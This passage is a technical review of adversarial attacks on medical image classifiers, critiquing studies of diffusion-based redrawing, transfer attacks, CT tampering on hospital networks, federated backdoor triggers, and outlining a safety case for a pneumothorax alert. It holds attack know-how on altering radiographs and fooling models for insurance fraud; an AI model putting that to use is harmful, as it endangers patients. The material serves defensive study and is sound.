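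Medghalchi and colleagues do state their settings, but their PGD results are also puzzling. With 200 steps and a budget of 0.03, PGD fooled a DenseNet-121 on 57% of scans, while one step of FGSM with a budget of 0.05 fooled it on 88%. The larger budget could explain part of the gap, but on a 0 to 1 scale, 0.03 is more than seven grey levels, which is usually more than enough to fool an undefended network.

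It's also unclear which images the AUCs cover. Pal and colleagues say they kept the successful attacks for evaluation. For atelectasis, an attack succeeds when the score is on the wrong side of 0.5. If the test included only successful attacks, every healthy patient would score higher than every patient with atelectasis, and the AUC would be zero. The reported AUCs are 0.39 to 0.56, so the test presumably included failed attacks too, but Pal and colleagues don't give a success rate.

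The experiment also lacks a control. Compressing a radiograph, adding noise and restoring it can change fine texture even when nobody has tuned the prompt. Pal and colleagues could measure this effect by redrawing each image with an ordinary prompt such as "chest X-ray" and testing the classifier on the result. If the DenseNet's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.60, for example, most of the damage would come from the redrawing itself. This control would be especially useful because the researchers don't mention retraining Stable Diffusion on radiographs.

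### Did the disease stay the same?

Pal and colleagues report that the clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn atelectasis images and 73.8% of the images from the 15-finding task. The 73.8% figure appears only in the abstract.

A classifier's reading may change because the attack changed the visible disease. If the generator removes the fluid around a lung, a classifier that stops reporting fluid is correct, but the test counts it as fooled. Up to 26 of 100 redrawn images from the 15-finding task could be cases like this.

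There are less worrying explanations for the lower figure. A reading that covers 15 findings has more chances to change than a reading that covers one. If the clinician changed each finding independently only 2% of the time, at least one of the 15 would change in 26% of images, which matches the reported rate. Clinicians also sometimes read the same radiograph differently the second time. A second reading of unaltered images would show how much of the 26% is ordinary inconsistency.

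Pal and colleagues refer to one clinician and don't report how many images that person read. The percentages could come from as few as 49 atelectasis images and 42 of the others. With 42 images, the 73.8% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, although the gap between the two tasks would still be too large to attribute to chance.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to deliberately change the disease shown in mammograms, inserting cancerous tissue into healthy images and removing it from others. The altered versions changed a cancer detector's answer on 251 of the 363 mammograms (69.1%) it had originally read correctly. Removing cancer changed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and inserting it did so on 209 of 319.

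In one sense, the detector was working properly. When Zhou and colleagues graded its answers by what the altered images were supposed to show, its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images. Five breast radiologists, asked only whether each image was real, spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Making the detector ignore such changes would also make it ignore real tumours, so hospitals need a way to detect altered files instead.

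The two kinds of attack therefore call for different defences, and a reading study can tell them apart. Radiologists would read the original, a plain reconstruction and the attacked version of each image, in random order and several weeks apart, without knowing which was which. The researchers would count an attack as successful only if it changed the classifier's answer but not the radiologists' diagnosis.

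### Retraining on stored images

Pal and colleagues tested three defences on a network whose AUCs without any defence match the EfficientNet's for 15 findings. Its AUC on clean images was 0.7989.

| Attack | No defence | Gaussian smoothing | JPEG compression | Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | Adversarial training, 75% attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
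| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |
| Redrawn | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |

Smoothing and compression barely helped. Adversarial training with 75% attacked images raised the AUC under PGD from 0.4959 to 0.5985, recovering about a third of the lost AUC. Under the new redrawing attack, it recovered about a quarter, raising the AUC from 0.4441 to 0.5362, which is still close to guessing.

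This was a weak form of adversarial training because Pal and colleagues didn't recompute the attacks as the weights changed. They generated the attacked images once, added them to the training set with their original labels, and retrained the classifier. Suppose the original network recognises fluid partly by a fine texture, which the stored images disguise. Retraining may teach the network to rely on the sharpness of rib edges instead. It would then do better on the stored images, but a new attack could blur the edges.

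Pal and colleagues don't say whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained network when they tested it. If they reused images computed against the old weights, the improved scores come from a transfer attack, and a white-box attack on the new weights would probably lower them. They also don't report the retrained network's AUC on clean images, so we don't know how much the defence reduces performance on those images, if at all.

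Wrong labels may have made the training less effective. If about a quarter of the redrawn images no longer showed the same findings, training with their original labels taught the network to report diseases that weren't visible. The test labels have the same flaw, so a correct reading of a changed image counts as an error. The low AUCs are therefore poor evidence that redrawing is harder to defend against than pixel noise. Better labels and newly computed attacks might give quite different results.

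### Images made from altered reports

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, start from the radiology report instead of the image. With a radiologist's help, they listed 17 clinical concepts, such as a nodule or an enlarged heart, and wrote software to find them in MIMIC-CXR reports. The software changes a patient's list of concepts, edits the report to match, and gives the new text to a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to chest X-rays, which generates an image without using the patient's radiograph.

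Some edits to the report keep the same disease. For example, the software might replace a sentence about fluid around the lung with one about the meniscus sign, the curved upper edge that such fluid often has. Other edits add a second disease, such as pneumonia. Rafferty and colleagues made four new images for each of 3,590 test cases and tested seven networks on the resulting 14,360 images.

The attack's reported success rate was 47.3% when the disease stayed the same, 88.2% when another was added, and 80.1% overall. It is a black-box attack, since making the images doesn't involve the classifier. These rates are remarkably high for a process that doesn't search for the classifier's weaknesses.

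The scoring explains much of the 88.2%. The networks choose among six classes, and an image with an added disease counts as correctly read only if the original class and the new one are the top two. Ranking the six classes at random would meet that condition once in 15 tries, so the attack would count as successful 93% of the time.

Healthy patients make the problem worse. They account for about 56% of the images with an added disease, because "healthy" has only one concept and all four of its edits have to add something. For these images, Rafferty and colleagues treat "healthy" and the added disease as the correct top two. They therefore count a network as fooled if it recognises an added pneumonia and ranks "healthy" last, even though that is a sensible answer.

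The 47.3% is more informative, because the expected answer stays the same. But Rafferty and colleagues didn't test images generated from unedited reports, and they don't report having clinicians check that the new images show what the text describes. If the generator draws small nodules badly, the networks will miss them whether or not anyone has edited the report. The AUCs fit this explanation, since all seven networks fell to between 0.524 and 0.547 on the generated images from starting values between 0.653 and 0.848.

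Rafferty and colleagues also conclude that networks that resist standard attacks can be especially vulnerable to theirs. But the differences are small, with overall success rates between 76.1% and 82.2%.

### Does training against pixel noise carry over?

None of these chest X-ray experiments shows how a model trained to resist pixel noise performs against a redrawing attack. Pal and colleagues describe retraining on generated images, and Rafferty and colleagues used networks without adversarial training. Han, Mouton and others tested their adversarially trained chest X-ray models only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Their robust accuracies apply to those attacks, and nobody has shown that they extend to redrawn images.

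Results on everyday photographs suggest they may not. The table, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), shows the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack moves parts of the image slightly instead of changing their brightness.

| Attack used in training | Clean (%) | Limited change per pixel (%) | Limited total change (%) | Spatial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
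| Limited change per pixel | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Limited total change | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |

Each network did best against the attack it had trained on. The one trained on limited pixel changes kept 49.0% accuracy under that attack but 4.8% under the spatial one, because a small shift in position can change pixel values a lot. If a rib is 60 grey levels brighter than the lung beside it, moving its edge by one pixel changes the pixels along that edge by up to 60 levels. A radiologist would hardly notice, but 60 levels is 15 times the limit of 4/255 that Mouton and colleagues used in training.

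Song and colleagues found a similar gap with generated images. They attacked three adversarially trained networks, two that read digits and one that classified faces. PGD fooled them between 10.4% and 59.9% of the time, and generated images fooled them between 84.2% and 91.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the PGD attacks were limited to small changes and any wrong answer counted as a success, while a generated image succeeded only if the network gave a specific wrong answer chosen in advance.

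They also attacked a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Generated digits fooled it 88.8% of the time. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered only small changes to existing images.

Broader training may help. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks they hadn't been trained on. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced a form of adversarial training that carried over to new kinds of attack without rejecting any images. It trains on attacks limited by how different the image looks instead of by how much each pixel changes.

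Pixel attacks are still a useful first test. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, but that passing doesn't show it would withstand them. A fairly simple experiment is still missing for chest X-rays. Researchers would train one network normally and another with PGD at a stated budget, then run the redrawing attack separately against each network's weights. They would compare the results with plain reconstructions and count only images that radiologists still read the same way.

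## Who could alter an X-ray before the model reads it

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher already has the image file and the model's weights. A real attacker would have to get access to the image and obtain either the weights or a good substitute. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) mapped the computers a hospital scan passes through and tested one weak point in a working radiology department. They studied CT, but radiographs generally travel through the same kind of system.

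### From the detector to the radiologist

The X-ray machine's workstation turns the detector's signal into a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends it over the hospital's network to a central archive. If the hospital uses a classifier, a copy goes to the classifier's server, which shrinks the image and converts its brightness scale before the model reads it. A radiologist opens the archived image on another computer and writes the report that the treating doctor will act on.

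| Where the image is | Who could change it | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine's workstation | Technicians, service engineers, malware | A repeat radiograph |
| Network between machine and archive | Anyone with a foothold in the internal network | A fingerprint or digital signature made at capture |
| Archive | Administrators, or someone using their passwords | The same fingerprint or signature, and access logs |
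| Classifier's server | IT staff or the software's supplier | Converting the archived file again and comparing the pixels |
| Radiologist's computer | Malware on that computer | Opening the image on a different computer |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that software computes from the whole file. Changing a single pixel changes the code completely. In a 2019 policy article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested storing a hash when the machine takes the image and comparing it with the hash of the file that reaches the model. An attacker who can edit the stored hash could replace it with one that matches the altered image. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires a secret key, which can stay inside the X-ray machine. DICOM already allows signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen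 a hospital archive use them.

Neither method helps if someone alters the image before the machine signs it. The check also has to happen before the classifier's server resizes the image, since resizing changes the hash.

Whether a radiologist sees the change depends on where the attacker makes it. If the attacker alters the archived file before anyone opens it, both the radiologist and the classifier get the altered image, so the change has to be subtle. If the attacker alters only the copy on the classifier's server, the radiologist sees the original, and the change could be as crude as a black rectangle. A small perturbation budget is therefore a realistic limit only when a person looks at the same file the model reads.

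Most experiments change the pixels just before they enter the network. An attacker who altered the archived file would also have to allow for the shrinking and rounding that come later. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker who knows how the file is converted can plan for it, for example by shifting all the original pixels that will be merged into one pixel in the same direction.

### The hospital test

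With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues got onto the network between its CT scanner and its archive, then scanned a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, once unencrypted to an internal viewing service and once to the archive, over a connection that should have hidden the contents but didn't. They report that they could intercept and manipulate scans. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because it wasn't common practice. The test shows that an outsider could reach the images in a working hospital, but evidence from one hospital and one supplier in 2019 can't establish how common the problem is now.

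In a separate experiment on public CT scans, Mirsky and colleagues used an image generator to add lung tumours to 30 scans and remove them from 30 others. Three radiologists, who didn't know about the tampering, read every scan. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of the 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. A prize-winning cancer detection model reported cancer in all 30 scans of the first group and missed it in 26 of the 30 in the second. (The paper's introduction says that the model misdiagnosed every altered scan, but its results table shows these four exceptions.)

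Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only a little. In a second trial with 20 scans, added tumours still fooled them 60% to 70% of the time and removals 87% to 90% of the time (the paper's own figures differ).

### Motives

Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 article is mainly about financial incentives. In the United States, insurers usually pay doctors and hospitals for each service, and the article puts medical fraud at $250 billion. Many providers already bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Insurers use software to catch this and have begun to ask for images as proof. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier rates the photograph as suspicious. With chest X-rays, an insurer might pay for a hospital stay only if a classifier detects pneumonia.

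Drug trials offer a second motive. Regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment works. If they allow this, a company could add adversarial noise to the images taken after treatment so the model reports an improvement that didn't happen. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that the correct diagnosis is often uncertain. A cheat could alter only borderline cases, where no reviewer could prove the model's answer was wrong.

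In these examples the attacker is the hospital or company that submits the image, so it doesn't have to break into anything to change it. This makes the hash a weaker safeguard, because if the hospital stores its own hashes, the insurer has to trust the hospital not to change them. To avoid this, the X-ray machine would have to send each hash to someone the hospital can't influence.

### Easier ways to cheat

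Someone who can change an image can usually do something simpler than compute adversarial noise. Without knowing anything about the model, they can submit another patient's radiograph, draw or erase a shadow, or change the written report. The report is the most direct target for an attacker who wants to harm a patient, because the treating doctor relies on it. The CT experiment strengthens this objection because its altered scans fooled radiologists as well as the model, while pixel noise fools only the model.

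Finlayson and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect fraudsters to begin by submitting other patients' images and to turn to adversarial noise only after insurers check that each image belongs to the right patient.

The simpler methods leave evidence. A radiologist can compare a swapped image with the patient's earlier ones and notice that an old rib fracture has vanished. Anyone can reopen the image and check a false report against it. Crude edits can look wrong. When Mirsky and colleagues had software paste real tumours into ten scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. An image attacked with pixel noise, however, still belongs to the right patient and shows the right disease, so a reviewer would probably conclude that the model had made an ordinary mistake.

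In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) also argue that attackers are more likely to add noise than fake disease, because realistic fake disease is hard to produce. Better image generators have since weakened that argument.

Adversarial noise therefore makes most sense for an attacker when the model's answer has consequences before a person reads the image, someone may check the image later, and the attacker can't change the model's output directly. Automated insurance claims and drug trials could meet all three conditions, but a hospital where a radiologist promptly reads every image mostly doesn't.

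### Known attacks up to December 2026

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found an adversarial attack in health care. A brief search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no documented case of anyone altering images to fool an imaging model in clinical use. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a hospital may not notice an attack or choose not to publicise it.

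The nearest case involved research software, not a model in clinical use. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents in September 2026 to take control of a university server running MONAI Label, a program research teams use to label scans and train imaging models. Amazon, which investigated the intrusion, believes the hackers entered a second university network the same way but hasn't confirmed it. Intruders on such a server might be able to copy a model's weights or tamper with its training labels.

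There is also little public information about attacks on radiology. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Chen said that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically, but that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000. Without data, nobody can check the claimed increase. Across health care as a whole, criminals often make money in a simpler way than altering X-rays. They use ransomware, typically locking an organisation's files and demanding payment. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations in 2025.

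### Attacking a model without its weights

White-box methods matter even when the target's weights are secret, because an outsider can train a substitute model and transfer attacks from it. Bortsova and colleagues used ChestX-ray14 to test how much the success of such attacks depends on the similarity between the two models.

They divided the development images into two halves of about 43,000 images each, with no patient in both. They trained DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 networks on one half or the other, starting from either ImageNet or random weights. The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, which could change each pixel by up to about two and a half grey levels. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both network designs.

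| Attacker's substitute model | Both models pretrained on ImageNet | Neither model pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Same design, same images | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Different design, same images | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Same design, other half of the images | Not reported | 0.56 |
| Different design, other half of the images | Not reported | 0.65 |

Starting from the same public pretrained weights as the target helped an attacker about as much as knowing the target's architecture. The AUC fell by 0.28 when the attacker had only the shared pretraining and by 0.27 when the attacker had only the right architecture. Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 transfer attack, which reduced accuracy to 15.1%, had both advantages.

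Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some of the features they learned from everyday photographs, and so tend to make the same mistakes. The results on other kinds of image only partly support this explanation. On retinal photographs, where pretraining most improved performance on unaltered images, the attack reduced the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. On tissue slides, where pretraining didn't help, attacks transferred less well between pretrained networks of the same design than between networks that started from random weights. Three kinds of image are too few to establish a rule.

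Training the substitute on different images also weakened the attack, though less than using a different design did. When the substitute had the same design but was trained on only half as many images, all from other patients, the AUC was 0.59. Even this test favored the attacker, because all the images came from the same institution. An outsider would probably have to use radiographs from another hospital, with different machines and labels. However, neither attack was designed to transfer, so a determined attacker might achieve better results than these.

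The researchers judged the changes to the radiographs to be subtle but already visible when they compared the images side by side. Bortsova and colleagues caution that an outsider's changes may become visible before they do much damage, so Ma and colleagues' conclusion that medical models are especially easy to attack may not hold for such an attacker.

### Published weights and joint training

An attacker doesn't need a substitute model when the target's weights are public, as they are for the TorchXRayVision models that Ghamizi and colleagues attacked. If a company fine-tunes a public model for its own product, the attacker at least has a model similar to the target.

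Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical systems to keep the network design, starting weights and details of the training data private, while still publishing how they evaluated the system. They also suggest avoiding ImageNet pretraining where possible. On chest X-rays, that would have lowered the AUC on unaltered images from 0.78 to 0.75, or from 0.69 to 0.64 for models trained on only about 4,000 images. Hiding which patients a model learned from also makes it harder for a hospital to judge whether the model suits its own patients, and secrecy does not stop an insider who can copy the weights.

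Federated training lets several hospitals build one model without sharing patients' images, and it usually gives every hospital the complete model. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back. A dishonest employee or an intruder at any one hospital could therefore compute white-box attacks, but to use them at another hospital, they would still need a way to alter its images. An insurer that adopted the shared model would be more exposed, because a participating hospital would know the weights and also supply the images.

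In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) simulated federated training with five participants, one of them compromised. They used small images of bowel tissue, abdominal CT and kidney cells, not chest X-rays. With ordinary averaging, their weakest PGD attack reduced accuracy from 84.74% to 37.84% on bowel tissue and from 90.12% to 77.01% on CT.

These figures probably understate the danger. The attack had a budget of 0.01 but took only ten steps of 0.0006, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.006. One step of FGSM, which uses the whole budget, reduced accuracy on CT more, to 66.34%. Falling accuracy on altered test images shows only that the finished model is vulnerable. It does not establish Fime and colleagues' claim that the altered images corrupt the shared model through averaging.

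In a separate experiment, the compromised participant did corrupt the training, teaching the shared model to give a wrong answer whenever an image contained a hidden trigger. With ordinary averaging, the trigger worked on 99.93% of bowel tissue images, but accuracy on clean images fell to 18.69%, which the other hospitals would notice. With a method that keeps each participant's weights closer to the shared ones, the trigger worked only about half the time, but clean accuracy stayed at about 76%, roughly what it had been without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the corrupted model.

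### Predicting crime and testing the worst case

White-box results are a poor forecast of crime. A rough estimate of the risk would multiply three probabilities:

chance of a successful attack = chance that someone tries × chance that they can alter the image × chance that the altered image fools the model

A white-box test measures only the last of these, and only for an attacker who has the weights. Raising that figure from 50% to 100% doubles the total, but nobody has a good estimate of the first two. A more realistic test would train the substitute on another hospital's images, alter the stored file instead of the network's input, and ask radiologists whether they notice anything. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that companies testing their own products may reasonably leave out attackers who know everything about the system.

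A white-box test is useful even if no one ever attacks the model. The tester searches for the smallest changes to an X-ray that can reverse the model's diagnosis. This shows whether the model depends on patterns that a radiologist would ignore. The tester should have the weights, the conversion software and the details of any defence, because a failed attack proves little.

A model that fails such a test won't necessarily make mistakes on ordinary noisy images. Finlayson and colleagues say that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident. A control experiment by Bortsova and colleagues supports this. They shuffled the attack's pixel changes into random positions, and the average AUC on chest X-rays stayed at 0.75, the same as with no attack. Developers have to test a model on unaltered radiographs from other hospitals and machines to find out whether the patterns it relies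 on also fail in normal use.

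## What a safety case for a pneumothorax alert would need

Attack tests and tests on other hospitals' radiographs each give a hospital part of the evidence it needs before using a classifier, and a safety case combines that evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

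AMLAS comes from the University of York and covers only the machine-learning part of a system. The hospital and manufacturer have to supply the safety requirements for the system as a whole and decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer then works through six stages, and a bad result at any stage can mean going back to an earlier one:

1. Scoping: decide what the model must do for the whole system to be safe.
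2. Safety requirements: turn that into requirements a team can test.
3. Data management: collect images that match the patients, machines and diagnoses in those requirements.
4. Model learning: train the model and record why the team chose it.
5. Verification: test it independently, on images the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: connect it to the hospital's systems and test it there.

Few full safety cases have been published. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the whole process for a car's emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

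This section uses an invented example. A hospital takes chest X-rays of 10,000 patients a year, and 200 of them (2%) have a pneumothorax. A classifier analyzes each X-ray as it arrives and moves suspected cases of pneumothorax to the top of the radiologist's list. The developer can supply a standard model or an adversarially trained one.

### Intended use

The tool reads frontal radiographs of adults, taken on approved X-ray machines, and changes only the order of the reading queue. A radiologist still reads every image. US rules for this type of software (21 CFR 892.2080) similarly let it notify clinicians but not remove cases from the queue.

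AUC can't show whether a tool suits its intended use, because it stays the same however the hospital uses the scores. A missed alert may delay the patient's care by half an hour in one hospital, but by ten hours in another where staff leave every night-time image without an alert until morning. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers of a cancer screening system to document the clinical pathway and how closely an independent clinician checks the output. The pneumothorax tool needs the same description, including how long an image without an alert may wait.

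The description should also cover patients who already have a chest drain. Their doctors know about the pneumothorax, so an alert usually adds little. Patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet stand to gain the most.

### Hazards

| Hazard | Ordinary cause | What an attacker could do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alert | A small pneumothorax or a poor image | Push the score below the threshold | Sensitivity at the threshold |
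| Delayed alert | A slow server or many other alerts | Overload the server or create false alerts | Time from X-ray to reading |
| False alert | A skin fold that looks like the edge of a lung | Push a healthy patient's score above the threshold | False alerts per 100 radiographs |

Suppose the standard model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It alerts the radiologist to 180 of the 200 pneumothoraces and raises 490 false alerts among the other 9,800 patients, so only 27% of its alerts are right. That may be acceptable, because a list of 100 radiographs would contain about seven alerts, which the radiologist could read in about 20 minutes at three minutes each.

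An attacker who adds 30 false alerts to the list could delay the reading of a real pneumothorax by 90 minutes, even though the model detected it. AUC doesn't measure this delay, so the safety case needs a separate limit on it.

If the radiologist still reads the whole list, a missed alert does less direct harm than it may seem. When the alert is missed for a patient in the middle of a list of 100, three or four patients with alerts move ahead, which delays the reading by about ten minutes. The greater danger is that the hospital comes to rely on the alerts and reduces night staff or reads the other images less carefully. The safety case should treat such changes as new hazards.

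### Threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they know, what they can access and what they want. AMLAS gives little guidance on writing one. Hawkins and colleagues mention adversarial behaviour only briefly, as one source of bad inputs after deployment. They count a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects the safety of the model's output, as it does here.

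The hospital can begin by listing the places where someone could alter an image, from the X-ray workstation to the classifier's server. For each place, it decides whether the attacker would have the model's weights and whether a radiologist would see the altered file. Adversarial training does nothing to stop an attacker who can replace the classifier's copy of the image with a different one.

Against that attacker, the hospital needs an integrity check, such as a digital signature from the X-ray machine that the classifier's server verifies. To gather evidence that the check works, testers swap, edit and resave images at each point in a copy of the hospital's system, then count how many altered images still reach the model. A model's AUC on research files doesn't show whether the check would stop them.

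The safety case would also need to specify what the software does when an image fails the signature check. If the software skips the image, an attacker can suppress an alert by damaging the signature, without knowing anything about the model. A safer design sends the image to a radiologist with a warning and notifies the security team. The hospital also needs a plan for when hundreds of images fail at once, which could be caused by an attack or a faulty software update.

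### Sensitivity at the alert threshold

Hawkins and colleagues require every set of safety requirements to cover both performance and robustness. For an X-ray screening tool, they expect some of the requirements to set true positive and false positive rates, taking into account what human experts achieve and who checks the results. The pneumothorax tool might have this one:

"At the threshold used in the hospital, the model shall raise an alert for at least 85% of pneumothoraces."

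A measured sensitivity of 0.90 doesn't prove that the model meets it, because the test set might have been lucky. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval should be at least 0.85:

s − 1.96 · √( s(1 − s) / n ) ≥ 0.85

Here s is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of pneumothoraces in the test. The developer needs about 140 cases if s = 0.90, but about 1,090 if s = 0.87, the adversarially trained model's sensitivity in this example. At 2% prevalence, finding 1,090 cases means collecting radiographs from about 54,000 consecutive patients. Han and colleagues' CheXpert test set probably had seven pneumothoraces, far too few to support a requirement like this.

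The test labels also have to be correct. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists agreed with fewer than 40% of CheXpert's pneumothorax labels, so a test against such labels could pass a bad model or fail a good one. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye disease study in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of a majority vote.

The attack test should also use the hospital's threshold. Testers take radiographs that show a pneumothorax and look for changes, allowed by the threat model, that push the pneumothorax score below the threshold. They should target that one score, because an attack that raises the total loss over 14 findings may not suppress the alert. Much of the damage may not show up in AUC, as happened under one of Xu and colleagues' attacks on CheXNet.

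In the invented example, sensitivity under attack is 0.40 for the standard model and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. The safety case should treat both figures as upper limits, since a stronger attack might reduce sensitivity further. It should also describe the attack in enough detail for an outside tester to try to find a stronger one.

### Results by finding and patient group

An average can conceal failure in exactly the patients who need the alert. Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax images in a test set show a chest drain, as in Oakden-Rayner's sample from ChestX-ray14. A model that detects 98% of the cases with a drain and 58% of those without one has an overall sensitivity of

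0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.58 = 0.90

It meets the requirement above even though it misses 42% of the untreated patients. The requirement should therefore apply to patients without a drain, and the safety case should report separate results for small and large pneumothoraces and for images taken at the bedside.

Hawkins and colleagues give a similar warning about patients' characteristics. The data behind DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury came mostly from men (93.6%), although hospitals would use such a model for women too. For X-ray tools, they also suggest requiring images representative of the types of machine in use, because each type can leave its own artefacts.

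In a group with only 20 pneumothoraces, a sensitivity estimate of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A developer can pool images from several hospitals or admit that the evidence for that group is weak. Attack results also need to be broken down by group, because a faint pneumothorax may score only just above the threshold, where a small change to the image is enough to make the classifier miss it.

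If the classifier is multi-label, the safety case also needs separate results for each finding. The average AUC over 14 findings could rise even though the model got worse at detecting pneumothorax, because it got better at detecting an enlarged heart.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of disease. Of 100 patients with a score of 0.80, about 80 should have a pneumothorax. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten wouldn't change it.

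Calibration can fail just because a hospital has fewer sick patients than the training set. Suppose half the training images showed a pneumothorax and the model was calibrated on them. If the disease looks the same in the new hospital, where 2% of patients have it, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds:

new odds = old odds × (0.02 / 0.98)

A score of 0.90 corresponds to old odds of 9 to 1, so the new odds are about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16%. A radiologist who sees "90%" on the screen would badly overestimate the risk.

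If the tool only compares the score with a fixed threshold, poor calibration does no harm as long as the developer has tested sensitivity and specificity at that threshold in the hospital. Calibration matters more when the tool displays the score or uses it to rank suspected pneumothorax against other emergencies. Adversarial training may change the scores, so the developer should recheck calibration afterwards and choose a new threshold.

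### Radiologist and tool together

Hawkins and colleagues want the safety requirements to account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. With this tool, radiologists might read an image less carefully because it has no alert.

Suppose radiologists miss 5% of pneumothoraces without the tool, and that with it they miss 1% of those that have an alert and 20% of those that don't. The table shows how many they would miss among 200 patients, assuming the attack is too subtle to mislead a radiologist directly.

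| Reading method | No attack | Attack on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Radiologist with standard model | 5.8 | 24.8 |
| Radiologist with adversarially trained model | 6.9 | 11.5 |

Without an attack, the standard model cuts missed cases by 42% and the adversarially trained one by 31%. When every image is attacked, radiologists perform much worse with the standard model than they would alone. Testing the model alone can't reveal this, because the result depends on how much a missing alert affects radiologists.

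Researchers could have radiologists read the same mix of cases without the tool, with the tool working normally, and with the tool running on attacked images that other clinicians have confirmed still show the pneumothorax. They would record missed cases, false diagnoses and how long each patient waited. The radiologists shouldn't know which images were attacked, and the share of pneumothoraces should be close to the real 2%, because people search harder when disease is common.

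The hospital can then run the tool in the background, a method Hawkins and colleagues call shadow deployment. The model scores real patients while the list keeps its usual order. They also describe a six-month hospital trial of an eye disease system that gives guidance to clinicians, who make the diagnoses and can override it. Shadow deployment and a trial like this would both help expose integration problems that tests on research files would miss, such as an unfamiliar file format or a server that can't keep up on Monday mornings.

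### Robustness to random changes

Most changes to a radiograph come from exposure, movement or equipment, and nobody has chosen them to fool the model. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure how often a model gives the right answer when the changes are random. For one image x with the correct label y:

R(x, γ) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

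Here f is the model's answer and γ limits the size of the change, as ε does in an attack. A value of 0.95 means the model is right for 95% of the random changes.

The linear model from the first section shows how far R can differ from robustness to an attacker. Random changes of one grey level per pixel almost never hide the pneumonia, so R is almost exactly 1, yet the calculated attack hides it every time under the same per-pixel limit.

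A tester can estimate R by sampling. If a model gives the right answer for 1,000 independent random changes to an image, its failure rate for that kind of change is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker doesn't choose changes at random and needs to find only one harmful change.

Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, under six kinds of natural corruption. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68% and an AUC of 98.46%, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but did hardly any better under motion blur, at 40.74%. These are pathology images, so we can't use the figures to predict how a pneumothorax model would perform.

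They do support testing each kind of corruption separately. The pneumothorax developer would have to choose random changes that match the variation in the hospital's radiographs, for example by measuring how much brightness and sharpness vary between its machines. If the test mostly uses mild changes, R will be high even if the model does badly on the severe ones.

### What a certified bound adds

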